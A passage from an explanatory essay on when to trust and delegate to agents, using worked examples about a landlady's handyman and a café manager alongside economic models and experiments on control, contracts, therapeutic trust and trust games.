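| 0.90 | £30 | £45 | −£20 |
| 0.95 | £55 | £55 | £130 |
| 0.99 | £75 | £63 | £250 |

A rise in p from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth £25 to her if the handyman only seals showers, but £150 if he has wider discretion. This difference is the basis for the claim that more justified trust permits more discretion. It also suggests giving more discretion to an agent who has proved too good to check. With these figures, the landlady would never hire him for the shower alone and leave him unchecked, because once p passes about 0.92 she does better by giving him more to decide. Dropping the test is the best use of her confidence in him only if she has nothing more to hand over.

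She needs much better evidence before giving a worker wider discretion, because doing so makes money if he does 95 per cent of jobs well but loses money if he does only 90 per cent well. The better worker would do ten good jobs in a row about 60 per cent of the time, and the other about 35 per cent, so a perfect record of that length favours the better worker by less than two to one.

It also matters whether the handyman does the work himself. When one agent passes a task to another, *Core Concepts* suggests multiplying the levels of trust along the chain as a default. If the handyman has a 0.95 chance of picking a sound subcontractor, and a sound subcontractor has a 0.95 chance of doing well, the combined chance is about 0.90. That is high enough for the shower but too low for the wider job.

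Delegating can pay even when the other person's judgment is no better than yours. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob want the same things, hold the same beliefs and use the same rule for deciding whether to open boxes that may contain gains or losses. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those and two more that contain only gains. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 a box and Bob 1.9, so she should let him act for her even if he charges up to 1.2 a box. If the extra boxes had held large losses that nobody could foresee, Bob's access to them would have been a reason not to delegate to him.

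None of this would justify letting the handyman make every decision she might face. That would require a much stronger condition, which philosophers call total trust.

### What the calculation leaves out

The landlady can't observe p directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even people who act on a definite probability are not fully certain it is right, and that treating a choice as one with known odds is a simplification, though often a highly useful one. The simplification does little harm for a single job, since she can average over the values she thinks possible, as she did with the man whose p might be 0.95 or 0.70. But she may have less evidence for that average than it appears.

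Coleman saw this happen in the sociology department at Columbia in the early 1950s. The professors had little contact with graduate students but often talked about them. One professor would think well of a student because a colleague did, and the colleague would then take this as confirmation of his own opinion. The student's reputation rose quickly and collapsed when somebody looked at his work. Similarly, when three neighbours praise a handyman, only one may know his work, and the other two may be repeating her opinion.

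The value of L can also be hard to settle. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, asked people for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would give up a sure payoff, which directly measures a break-even probability. People named a higher chance when another person controlled the outcome than when luck did. One explanation is that betrayal causes a hurt that bad luck doesn't. If the landlady would pay £100 to avoid that feeling, and a bad job would always mean that the handyman had cheated her, L becomes £500 and the break-even probability rises from 0.84 to about 0.87. So a person who demands better odds from people than from luck may be counting a real harm, and her caution alone doesn't show that she undertrusts them.

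Some losses cannot be recovered. At a 0.95 chance of success, wider discretion earns the landlady an average of £130 a time, but she has a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in twenty such projects. If a single loss of £2,700 would force her to sell the flat, she will probably never earn that average. The formula suits people who can absorb a loss and carry on. Anyone else should set L well above the repair bill, or stay at a level where they could survive the worst outcome.

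Finally, agents respond to how principals treat them, so p can depend on the decision it is used to make. Coleman notes that the principal often hands over what the agent needs to succeed. A bank works with its depositors' money, so if enough of them doubt it and withdraw, it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, a landlady who doubts her handyman might allow him two hours for a four-hour job, get a leaking shower, and conclude that she was right to doubt him. Trust can also raise p if people work harder for someone who relies on them. A principal might then reasonably trust a new agent slightly more than his record warrants, perhaps through a short trial on a job where L is small.

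## The view that incentives and checks can replace trust

A principal who cannot tell whether an agent is trustworthy can try to arrange the work so that she doesn't need to know. She can pay him only when the work passes inspection, or remove the options that would let him harm her. Many economists and lawyers think most delegation in business works this way, and that the idea of trust adds little to explaining it.

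### Trust as calculated risk

The economist Oliver Williamson put this view most bluntly in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), where he argued that what businesspeople call trust is nearly always calculated risk. A wholesaler, for example, decides whether to ship goods before payment by weighing the customer's record, the orders the customer would lose by not paying, and what a court would do about it. Williamson thought that calling such a decision "trust" was redundant and sometimes misleading. He kept the word for family, friends and lovers, who do not calculate in this way. By his standard, the manager at Hambros who sent £200,000 to Amsterdam was making an unsecured loan at odds he liked, rather than trusting the Norwegian shipowner.

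Williamson's *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993) defends the assumption behind this view, that economic actors are opportunistic. He defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes hiding faults and breaking promises when doing so benefits them. Williamson thought that only some people behave this way, some of the time, but that it is expensive to find out beforehand who they are, so a sensible principal sets up arrangements that would still work if the other person cheated.

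Critics answer that trust describes economic life better than opportunism does. *Relational Contracting* (Masters et al., 2004) reports that people often do business with others who could take advantage of them. This doesn't settle much, because Williamson can reply that those people had calculated that the others probably wouldn't. According to *Trust v. Law (in a Box)*, the business law scholar Larry Ribstein broadly accepted the distinction between calculation and personal trust, but thought that trust could extend further beyond personal relationships than Williamson allowed.

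Toshio and Midori Yamagishi's *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) draws a distinction that is more useful for delegation. Assurance is expecting good treatment because of the other person's incentives, while trust is expecting it because of what you think the person is like. A homeowner who has held back the last £10,000 has assurance that the builder will return to finish the kitchen. If she has paid in full and still expects him to return because he seems conscientious, she trusts him.

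If trust includes any expectation of good work that the principal is willing to depend on, then assurance is one source of trust and calculated risk is a form of it. That definition removes most of Williamson's objection to the word but leaves a practical disagreement about evidence. If he is right, a principal can usually manage by studying the agent's incentives and seldom needs to know what the agent is like.

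Relying on incentives is attractive because they are often easier to see than character. A homeowner can read a payment schedule, for example, but the assurance it gives her ends when she makes the last payment, and a badly fitted waste pipe may take two years to rot the cupboard under the sink.

### Delegating to someone who wants something else

Economists have worked out in some detail how to delegate to an agent who does not share the principal's aims. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) uses a model in which the best decision for the principal depends on a fact that only the agent can observe, and the agent prefers a somewhat different decision. If x is the decision, θ is the principal's ideal and y(θ) is the agent's, the principal loses (x − θ)² and the agent loses (x − y(θ))². Squaring makes one large mistake worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

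Suppose a woman owns a beach café that she rarely visits. The right amount of ice cream for her to order for tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 litres. Only her manager, who has seen the forecast and the coach bookings, knows the amount. He always wants to order 10 litres more than that, because customers complain to him when the ice cream runs out, while she pays for whatever melts. Her loss in pence is the square of the error in litres, so an error of 10 litres costs her £1 and one of 20 litres costs her £4.

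If she decides without him, she should order 50 litres every day, and she loses £8.33 a day on average. If she lets him decide, he orders 10 litres too much every day, and she loses £1 a day.

She could instead ask him for the figure and place the order herself. But if she believed whatever he told her, he would add 10 litres to it, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20. He can credibly tell her only whether the day will be quiet or busy. In the most informative arrangement that neither has a reason to abandon, he says "quiet" when the right amount is below 30 litres and "busy" when it is above 30. She orders 15 litres when he says "quiet" and 65 when he says "busy". On a day that needs exactly 30 litres he would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to shift the boundary. Her average loss under this arrangement is £3.08, three times what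 it costs her to let him decide.

Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that a principal does better to hand over a decision than to ask for advice when the agent's bias is small compared with her uncertainty, because an agent who fears that she will correct him gives vague advice. In the café, letting the manager decide works better than asking for advice or guessing until the manager's bias reaches about 29 litres.

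She can do a little better still by setting a maximum order. Espitia traces the study of such rules to the economist Bengt Holmström, who wrote in 1977 and 1984 about principals who fix a set of permitted actions and let the agent choose among them. The best ceiling for a manager with a 10-litre bias is 90 litres. It affects only the busiest days and cuts her loss to 87p. A ceiling matters more when the manager's aims are further from hers:

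| Arrangement | Average daily loss if he wants 10 litres too much | Average daily loss if he wants 30 litres too much |
|---|---|---|
| She always orders 50 litres | £8.33 | £8.33 |
| She asks him, then orders | £3.08 | £8.33 |
| He orders freely | £1.00 | £9.00 |
| He orders up to the best ceiling (90 or 70 litres) | £0.87 | £5.40 |

With a 30-litre bias he would call every day busy, so his advice is useless, and letting him order as much as he likes is worse for her than guessing. But she still gains by delegating if she caps his orders at 70 litres.

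These figures assume that the manager already knows what to expect tomorrow. If he has to call the coach companies to find out, he may not bother when the owner is likely to change his order anyway. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies this problem by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision, usually because he knows more. An owner who keeps the formal right but is too busy to use it will approve most of what her manager proposes. If she gives him that right, he has more reason to gather information, but she can no longer stop him when his choice suits only himself.

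The scheme doesn't depend on the manager's goodwill, but the owner does need to know how far his wishes differ from hers. If she thinks they differ by 30 litres when they differ by only 10, and caps his orders at 70, she loses £1.53 a day when she could have lost 87p. If she makes the opposite mistake and caps them at 90, she loses £6.33 when she could have lost £5.40. So she can still trust him too little or too much, even though the scheme was meant to do without trust. The cap limits the cost of these mistakes, and she could learn a good deal about his bias by counting leftovers for a month.

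A principal may also do better with an agent whose judgment is inaccurate. In one of Espitia's examples, a chief executive chooses a middle manager to set a subordinate's rewards. The manager will probably be reluctant to give low rewards, even when they are deserved. Espitia's results imply that the executive may do better with a manager who is overconfident in his own impressions, because he will see a poor performance as a very poor one, which offsets some of his reluctance. But to choose a manager on this basis, she would need to know a lot about both his reluctance and his overconfidence, even though incentives are supposed to spare her from having to trust him.

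### Work that nobody measures

The café owner's task is easy because she cares about one number and can see it. A kitchen contract covers some of what the homeowner wants and leaves the rest to the builder.

Incentives can worsen the part of the work they don't cover. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an agent divides his effort between work the principal can measure and work she can't, a stronger reward for the measured work draws effort away from the rest. A tiler paid by the square metre lays tiles quickly and may skip the waterproof layer behind them. Even economic theory favours weak incentives in this case. The homeowner might do better to pay him by the day, which gives him no reason to hurry, and rely on his pride in the work.

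Penalties are also limited by what the agent can pay. If a builder owns only a van and some tools, a clause charging him £100,000 for a collapsed ceiling deters him little more than a much smaller penalty would, since he would be bankrupt long before he paid it all. The homeowner can ask for insurance, but the insurer then has to worry about how careful the builder is, and will presumably charge for that risk.

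### Who checks the checkers

She could also pay someone to watch him, but the watcher is another agent she has to trust. *Should we trust in trust* likewise argues that people who rely on contracts implicitly trust the courts and other institutions to enforce the contracts without harming anyone who signs.

A check may itself require a lot of trust, as the example of the landlady's shower shows. The plumber's £15 test made it just worth hiring a handyman who is 70 per cent reliable, with an average gain of £5, but only on the assumption that the plumber never misses a bad seal. If he catches only two in three, perhaps because he sometimes signs the form without running the water, she loses an average of £25. To break even, she needs him to catch about 94 per cent of bad seals, so she should hire this handyman only if she has good reason to believe the plumber is that reliable.

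This still helps, because it is easier to find someone who can reliably run a shower for ten minutes than someone who can reliably seal it. Checks reduce the need for trust when the checker's task is simpler than the agent's, or when the checker's failures are easier to see. They reduce it much less when the checker must exercise the same judgement as the agent. A second surgeon who reviews whether an operation was necessary needs nearly as much skill as the first, and may have learned the same mistakes at the same hospital.

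The landlady could send a second plumber to check the first, and a third to check the second, but another £15 would more than use up her £5 gain. Institutions can avoid an endless chain of checkers by choosing ones whose interests conflict with the agent's, or by making two departments check each other, so that a fraud needs the cooperation of people who would profit by exposing it. Both methods make dishonesty harder, but somebody still has to judge whether the checkers are independent.

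Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be ineffective for AI agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

### Whether control drives out goodwill

A different objection is that checks damage the goodwill they are supposed to replace. If the builder would have worked hard anyway, he may respond to cameras in the kitchen by doing only what the contract requires.

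Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired people anonymously as principals and agents. Each agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or require him to give a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. Each agent said how much he would give in each case, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's two answers. An agent who cared only about his own points would give nothing when free and the bare minimum when controlled.

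| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given by agents left free | Average given by agents under control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Control reduced the principal's earnings in all three versions, although the difference in the last one was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The principal's choice to impose the minimum seems to have mattered more than the minimum itself. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 on everyone than when a principal chose it.

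A minimum raises what the least generous agents give and may lower what the others give, so its effect depends on the mix of agents. Suppose half the agents would give nothing if left free and half would give 40, for an average of 20. A minimum of 10 raises the first group to 10, and the principal gains if the second group still gives more than 30. If only one agent in ten would give nothing, she gains only if the others still give more than about 38.9. Control therefore makes most sense where bad agents are common, and may do harm where nearly everyone was already working well.

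Later experiments found the same reaction, but weaker. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 people. Some agents gave less under control, but the drop was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

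Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues also used Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire to ask their subjects how motivated they would feel in various imagined workplaces. The answers were similar to those Falk and Kosfeld had collected, even though behaviour in the game was different. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In that version the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits. People seem readier to punish a controlling boss when it costs them nothing, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask employees how they would react to monitoring.

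In Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's (2020) *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, principals chose how much to control agents. Each agent picked an effort from 1 to 10, and the principal could raise the minimum to 2 or 3. People played repeatedly, but they were matched so that an agent's behaviour in one round could not affect any principal he met later, so he had no reputation to protect. Effort increased with the level of control, and principals earned most at the highest level. Agents still rewarded principals who chose not to control them, and they did so more in a laboratory, where people had seen each other arrive, than over the internet.

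The difference fits the economist Bruno Frey's suggestion that control does more harm in close working relationships than in distant ones. Other experiments that Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer review mostly support it. David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval had agents do a real task while principals chose how often to audit them. Monitoring improved discipline by more than it reduced goodwill, and tighter monitoring reduced effort only among pairs who had first talked face to face for five minutes. Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold found that control reduced effort more when the two people had already played a cooperative game together. But when another team grouped people by their taste in paintings, control was about equally effective within groups and between them.

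How a principal introduces a check also seems to matter. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that agents withheld effort when one side imposed control unilaterally, but not when the process took account of fairness. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that control had hidden costs even when the principal and the agent stood to gain from the same outcome, and that impersonal rules reduced those costs. This agrees with Falk and Kosfeld's result for the minimum that applied to everyone. For example, a builder may resent a client who photographs his work every evening, but not a building inspector who visits every site in the district.

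The experiments are fairly strong evidence against the claim that control usually backfires, but weaker evidence that it is harmless in ordinary work. In all the games with a minimum, effort is a single number that the principal can see perfectly, a limitation that Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer acknowledge. An agent who resents the minimum can respond only by lowering that number. But a resentful builder can meet every term of his contract and still not mention the damp patch he noticed behind the fridge. If control reduces effort that the principal can't see, these games would not detect it.

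### Contracts between firms

Companies face the same question when they decide how detailed a contract to write. If contracts replaced trust, partners who trusted each other would write short ones, while detailed contracts would be more common in poor relationships if they signalled distrust.

Stewart Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) gives some support to the view that incentives and checks can replace trust. Macaulay interviewed businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin and found that companies often left important terms vague and settled disputes without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue. Some thought that bringing in lawyers would spoil a good relationship. But the companies also wanted to do business again and keep their good name, so their deals depended a good deal on what the Yamagishis call assurance.

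Later surveys mostly found that contracts and trust tend to occur together. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002) asked managers about the information services their companies bought from outside suppliers. Deals with more carefully tailored contracts also tended to have more open and cooperative relationships, and deals with both tended to have better results. Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau (2015) pooled 149 studies in *Revisiting the Interplay Between Contractual and Relational Governance* and also concluded that contracts and trust generally support each other.

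Surveys like these can't show that a contract creates trust, because a company probably puts more work into both the contract and the relationship when a deal is important. The finding still makes sense, since contracts set out responsibilities as well as penalties. Even a homeowner and a builder who get on well benefit from writing down who orders the worktop and who measures the wall, because this prevents honest mistakes that each might otherwise blame on the other's bad faith.

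Williamson could accept nearly all of this. He might say that the companies chose sensible safeguards and then behaved well because the safeguards made it in their interest. The surveys cannot rule this out, because a manager who says she trusts a supplier may mean that he has good character or that he wants her next order.

### What checks leave to trust

The homeowner needs almost no trust in the builder for the gas supply, because she can state what she wants, a qualified inspector can test it in an hour, and the builder doesn't get paid until it passes. The same is true of much commercial work, and Gooen's claim that delegation needs justified trust in the agent is too strong for all these cases. The homeowner instead needs justified trust in the inspector and the terms of payment.

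The rotten joist is different because the builder finds it when she is away and could lay the new floor over it in an afternoon. An inspector who came the next day would see a sound floor. She could have paid somebody to watch him all week, but that would cost nearly as much as the builder, and the watcher would need to know about joists. She therefore depends on him to be the sort of person who would tell her about such discoveries. The higher levels of delegation consist largely of cases like this, because an agent who chooses the plan or the aim will inevitably see options that the principal never learns about.

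Checks can also make it harder to learn what sort of person a builder is. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002), in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, found that people whose partners had cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract. Once it was removed, they trusted their partners less than people who had cooperated without a contract trusted theirs. That inference is reasonable, because a builder who behaves well when he can't cheat has shown very little about what he would do if he could. Van Pelt (2023), in *Asymmetric Adjustment of Control*, predicts a less reasonable effect, that exercising tight control strengthens a principal's belief that agents are selfish and need controlling. The principal would then be slower to loosen control than she had been to tighten it.

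Some checks avoid this problem because they record the agent's choices without making them for him. If the homeowner lets the builder buy materials on her account and reads the receipts at the end of each month, he is free to overcharge her, but she will probably find out. If he charges her honestly for three months, she has evidence of his honesty that a ban on purchases could not have given her. But to get that evidence, she first had to give him the account and accept that the first month might go badly.

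## The view that trust must sometimes come before the evidence

The homeowner could learn whether her builder was honest with her money only by first giving him the purchasing account. Some philosophers go further and argue that trusting people helps make them trustworthy. On this view, a principal who waits for evidence that someone is trustworthy may prevent him from becoming so.

### Trusting people to make them trustworthy

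*Therapeutic trust* (Carter, 2022) gives the example of choosing someone to feed your pets while you are away for the weekend. You could ask a friend with a long record of reliability or your 16-year-old nephew, who has none. You might choose the nephew because you hope the task will make him more responsible. The philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh called this therapeutic trust in *The Ethics of Trust* (1960). *The Practical Rationality of Trust* takes up a harder case from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which a shopkeeper discovers that her new employee has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to leave him in charge of the till.

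Victoria McGeer (2008), in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment*, thinks trust that comes before the evidence works through hope. A parent who lends their teenage daughter the car, knowing she may misuse it, shows her a more responsible version of herself that she may try to live up to.

If McGeer is right, a principal can go wrong by relying only on an agent's record. Suppose a handyman has done 80 per cent of his past jobs well, below the landlady's break-even probability of 84 per cent, but her confidence in him would raise his chance of doing this job well to 86 per cent. Hiring him would earn her £10 on average, but she will turn him away if she looks only at his record.

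A principal who extends therapeutic trust still needs some reason to expect the agent to improve. A youth worker who has lent the club's keys to forty teenagers, and seen nearly all of them behave, has good evidence about how teenagers respond to trust, so her trust in the next one is justified in the ordinary sense even if she has only just met him. Therapeutic trust conflicts with Gooen's condition only when the principal has no such experience, or when she expects to lose on this job and hopes to gain from the agent's later conduct. Parents often accept that loss because they care more about the child growing up than about the car. A landlady has less reason to accept it, since she bears the loss while the handyman becomes conscientious, and he can then take the habit to other clients.

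This kind of trust also mainly affects the agent's willingness. A handyman who doesn't know how to seal a shower won't learn how from her confidence in him, though he may learn by doing the job.

### The wish to be well thought of

Philip Pettit's explanation in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) depends less on the agent's character. Most people want others to think well of them. A principal who openly relies on an agent shows him, and anyone watching, that she has a good opinion of him, which he will lose if he lets her down. Her trust therefore gives him a new reason to be reliable. This can work even if he is neither loyal nor especially honest, provided he cares what people think. In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004), Pettit defines trusting someone in the full sense as visibly relying on him and expecting this to strengthen his motive to prove reliable.

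But a builder who hides a rotten joist under a new floor keeps the homeowner's good opinion. Pettit's mechanism depends on something the agent stands to lose, so it is close to what the Yamagishis call assurance, and it weakens when the principal is unlikely to find out. McGeer's version, if it works, would cover such cases too, since a teenager who has come to think of herself as a careful driver has a reason to be careful on an empty road.

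The good opinion also has to seem sincere. If the builder suspects his client praises him only to get more work out of him, he has little reason to value it.

### The harm done by distrust

In October 2016 a man lost consciousness on a flight from Detroit to Minneapolis. Dr Cross, a black woman sitting two rows away, offered to help, and a flight attendant told her to put her hand down because the crew needed "actual physicians". D'Cruz (2017), in *Reasons to Renounce Distrust*, uses the incident to argue that philosophers have focused on the dangers of misplaced trust and neglected those of misplaced distrust. Unwarranted distrust insults people, takes opportunities away from them and can make them less trustworthy. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote in 1990 that strangers' fear of black men wears away the self-respect that people need in order to behave well.

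An experiment by Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) suggests a more ordinary way in which distrust confirms itself. White interviewers sat further away from black job applicants than from white ones and gave them shorter interviews. The researchers then trained interviewers to treat some white applicants the same way, and those applicants performed worse than those treated more warmly.

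On D'Cruz's account, people renounce distrust by entrusting someone with a thing they value while they are still suspicious of her, which gives her a chance to show what she is like. He later called the attitude behind this "humble trust". It includes doubting one's own feelings about who is trustworthy and being curious about who might respond well to trust.

Dr Cross's case is a clear example of undertrust, but it doesn't quite show that trust must come before evidence. The attendant could have asked a few questions about her training. And with a man unconscious, waiting was so dangerous that fairly weak evidence should have been enough.

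D'Cruz's argument is stronger where the evidence really is missing, because the same people may then be refused repeatedly. One landlady who turns away handymen without references does each of them little harm, but if every landlady in town does so, a newcomer can never get a reference. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky (2017) found that Airbnb hosts were about 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white ones. A guest whom hosts keep refusing likewise cannot build up the good reviews that would reassure the next host. No single host's G and L include that harm, so each host may be acting sensibly by the break-even formula while together they shut out people who would have behaved well.

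### Entrusting without confidence

*The Reasons of Trust* (Hieronymi, 2008) argues that much of this is not trust, or not fully. If somebody offered you £1,000 to believe that it will rain tomorrow, the money would be a reason to want the belief but no reason to think it true. Similarly, the fact that your trust would do your nephew good is no reason to think that he will feed the cat. For Hieronymi, full trust includes the belief that the person will do what you are trusting him to do, and that belief has to rest on his trustworthiness, not on the benefits of trusting him.

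They can still be good reasons to act. In a common drama class exercise, a student stands in a circle with her eyes shut and falls backwards for the others to catch her. If she believes they will catch her, she trusts them, however frightened she feels. If she really doubts it but falls anyway for the good of the group, Hieronymi would say that she has entrusted her body to them. In this case her fear is reasonable, and she has only decided that the risk is worth taking.

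People may care whether someone simply trusts them or has to overcome doubts to do so. Hieronymi imagines two people who have arranged to meet for dinner. During the day, one of them hears that the other's friends are celebrating at his favourite restaurant, and doubts that he will keep the appointment but decides to turn up anyway. When he arrives and learns of this, he is more likely to mind the doubt than to admire the decision to overcome it.

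Carter rejects the idea that therapeutic trust is second-rate. The nephew could complain that you don't really trust him, but he could just as reasonably thank you for trusting him when you weren't sure. Carter also argues that a victim's greater confidence doesn't by itself make a betrayal worse, because that confidence may have been completely irrational.

In therapeutic trust, a person is willing to depend on someone without much expectation that he will do well, so Hieronymi seems right about what it lacks. That doesn't make it a mistake to hand over the task. Her argument does count against a principal who talks herself into confidence because confidence would be useful. The shopkeeper may have excellent reasons for leaving the man with the till, but they make theft less likely only through whatever effect her gesture has on him. She should decide how much cash to leave there with that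 in mind.

Someone who trusts before she has the evidence can limit her possible loss without undermining the trust. Carter thinks a parent who lends a car to a teenager and buys extra insurance is still showing therapeutic trust. The insurance reduces the financial loss from a crash but leaves the driving to the teenager. Sending a team of adults along to prevent a crash would be a different kind of precaution. In the break-even formula, the parent has reduced L and left p for the teenager to determine.

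Whether the gesture works probably depends on whether the agent thinks the doubt behind it is reasonable. Hieronymi observes that someone who does may welcome the chance and try to earn more trust, while someone who doesn't may resent the attempt to improve them. The shopkeeper's employee, who knows he has a criminal conviction, might well be grateful. Dr Cross would have had every right to be offended if the attendant had let her treat the patient in order to build her character.

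### People who exploit it

Trusting people before there is evidence about them benefits those whom the evidence would show to be untrustworthy. In 1849 the New York police arrested William Thompson, who started conversations with well-dressed strangers and asked whether they had enough confidence in him to trust him with their watches until the next day. Some did, and the newspapers called him the "confidence man".

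A few exploiters can undo the benefit. Suppose the landlady's confidence raises most handymen's chance of doing a job well from 80 to 86 per cent, so that each earns her an average of £10 a job. A man who sees a trusting client as a chance to cut corners might do well only 30 per cent of the time, which costs her an average of £270 a job. One such man in every 28 cancels her gain from the other 27, and she will attract more of them if she is known to hire without references.

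The principal can also be the exploiter. In another of Carter's examples, a chief executive gives a junior employee too much responsibility, hoping the bond of trust will lead to romance. The executive is trying to build trust, but the employee may well fail at the task and has a lot to lose.

The case for trusting first is weakest when other people would bear the loss and have not agreed to it. The shopkeeper risks her own money, but a hospital that let a surgeon with a poor record operate, in the hope of making him more careful, would be putting its patients at risk.

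### Whether people repay trust

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe (1995) devised the standard experiment in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*. It resembles the game that Eve and Adam played, except that people choose how much to risk. Everyone got $10. People in one room could send any part of their money to a stranger in another room, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. The stranger then chose how much, if any, to send back. Nobody learned who their partner was, and the experimenters could not tell who had done what.

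A sender who expected the receiver to be purely selfish would have kept the $10, just as Eve would keep her points, but 30 of the 32 senders sent something. On average, they sent $5.16 and got back $4.66, a loss of 50 cents. Of the 28 who sent more than a dollar, 11 made a profit and 12 got back a dollar or less. When Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin (2011) pooled 162 later versions of the game, senders sent about half their money and receivers returned about 37 per cent of what they had available. If the money sent is tripled, that return would give a sender a profit of roughly a tenth of the amount sent.

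Some receivers would have shared the money with a stranger anyway, so these figures don't show that trust caused the repayment. James Cox (2004) tested this in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* by giving a second group, whom no sender had trusted, the same sums that senders' choices had produced for the first. The first group returned a little under $5 on average, and the second gave about $2.

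Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith (2003) found a similar difference in *Positive Reciprocity and Intentions in Trust Games*. One player could end the game with 20 each or pass the choice to a partner, who could pick 25 each or take 30 and leave 15. About two-thirds of partners chose the equal split when the player had decided to pass, but only a third did when the rules forced the player to pass.

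Pettit's explanation depends specifically on people living up to the confidence they think others have in them. Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo (2007) called this trust responsiveness and tested it in *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*. They asked the people taking the risk how confident they were of being treated well, gave their partners some evidence about the answers, and then asked the partners how confident they thought the risk-takers were. Partners who believed the other player was confident in them were more likely to behave well. Believing that the other player had been kind, or was in need, strengthened this effect but did little on its own.

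The result has a weakness because people who already intend to behave well may assume that others expect it of them, so the intention could produce the belief. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) tried to rule this out by telling people what their partners actually expected, and the link between expectations and generosity almost disappeared. A later experiment by Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner (2015) used a simpler game of giving and offers one explanation. Some people gave more when the other person expected more, others gave less, and the two reactions largely cancelled out.

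The experiments give more support to the claim that people repay a voluntary risk than to the claim that they live up to confidence. This is encouraging for therapeutic trust, because a doubtful principal can still take the risk. But the receivers had promised nothing and had no work to do. A sender who gets nothing back has learned that the receiver is selfish, which is not quite the same as learning that he would cheat a client.

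Evidence from workplaces is mixed. Sabrina Salamon and Sandra Robinson (2008) studied shops in a retail chain and found better sales and customer service where staff felt their managers trusted them, partly because these staff felt more responsible for results. Managers may also have trusted staff more because their shops did well, although the researchers collected data over time to reduce this problem. Michael Baer and colleagues (2015) surveyed London bus drivers and found that those who felt trusted were prouder, but also felt more work pressure and worried more about their reputation. Both the pressure and the worry were linked to exhaustion.

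### Trial periods

A principal can trust before she has the evidence and still keep the risk small. Suppose half the handymen in town do 95 per cent of jobs well, the other half do 60 per cent well, and a landlady can't tell which is which. On average, a good one earns her £55 a job and a weak one costs her £120, so hiring at random loses her £32.50 a job. She will hire nobody if she insists on evidence first, but if she picks a man at random and keeps him for twenty jobs, she can expect to lose £650.

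She could instead begin with ten jobs at a tenth of the stakes, such as fixing a shelf or a dripping tap. Each success is worth £10, each failure costs £40 and the overhead is £2 per job. The ten jobs cost her £32.50 on average, as much as one full job with a stranger. If enough of them go well, she then gives the man twenty full jobs.

| Successes required out of ten | Good handymen kept | Weak handymen kept | Average result of the full jobs |
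|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | £322 |
| 9 | 91% | 5% | £447 |
| 8 | 99% | 17% | £343 |

Nine is the best standard here. Before the trial, she put the chance that an unknown handyman would do the next job well at 0.775, below the 0.84 she needs. For a man who passes, it rises to about 0.93. After paying for the trial, she is about £414 ahead, compared with £550 if somebody had told her at the start which men were good.

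The trial gives each side of the dispute part of what it wants. The newcomer without references gets work, and the landlady doesn't risk a flooded flat to find out about him. About one good handyman in twelve still fails the trial through bad luck. The handyman also knows she hasn't made up her mind, so he may feel less need to live up to her confidence.

The figures hold only if he works the same way on trial as he does afterwards. Suppose the weaker half could do good work if they chose to. They do 95 per cent of the small jobs well because they want the larger ones, and slip to 60 per cent once they have them. They now pass as often as the good men. The trial earns the landlady £55, so it looks like a success, but the full jobs then lose her £594 on average. A longer trial wouldn't help, because both kinds of men would still produce the same record. The scheme loses money overall even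 if only some of the weak men behave like this, as long as they make up slightly more than one in five of all applicants.

The landlady can keep counting failures after the trial, and she would soon notice a man who botches two jobs in five. That protects her from careless work, but not from someone who waits for a single chance to take a large sum. If she raises the stakes gradually, an impatient cheat may steal while the loss is still small, but a patient one will wait. It would also help if the worker couldn't tell which jobs were tests, but she can risk a failure only on small jobs, and he can see which jobs are small.

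She also has to know which of the ten jobs went well. She can test a shelf by leaning on it, but she may not find out for months whether a shower seal holds, and by then the man might have done half of the twenty full jobs.

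## The view that you should delegate only what you could do yourself

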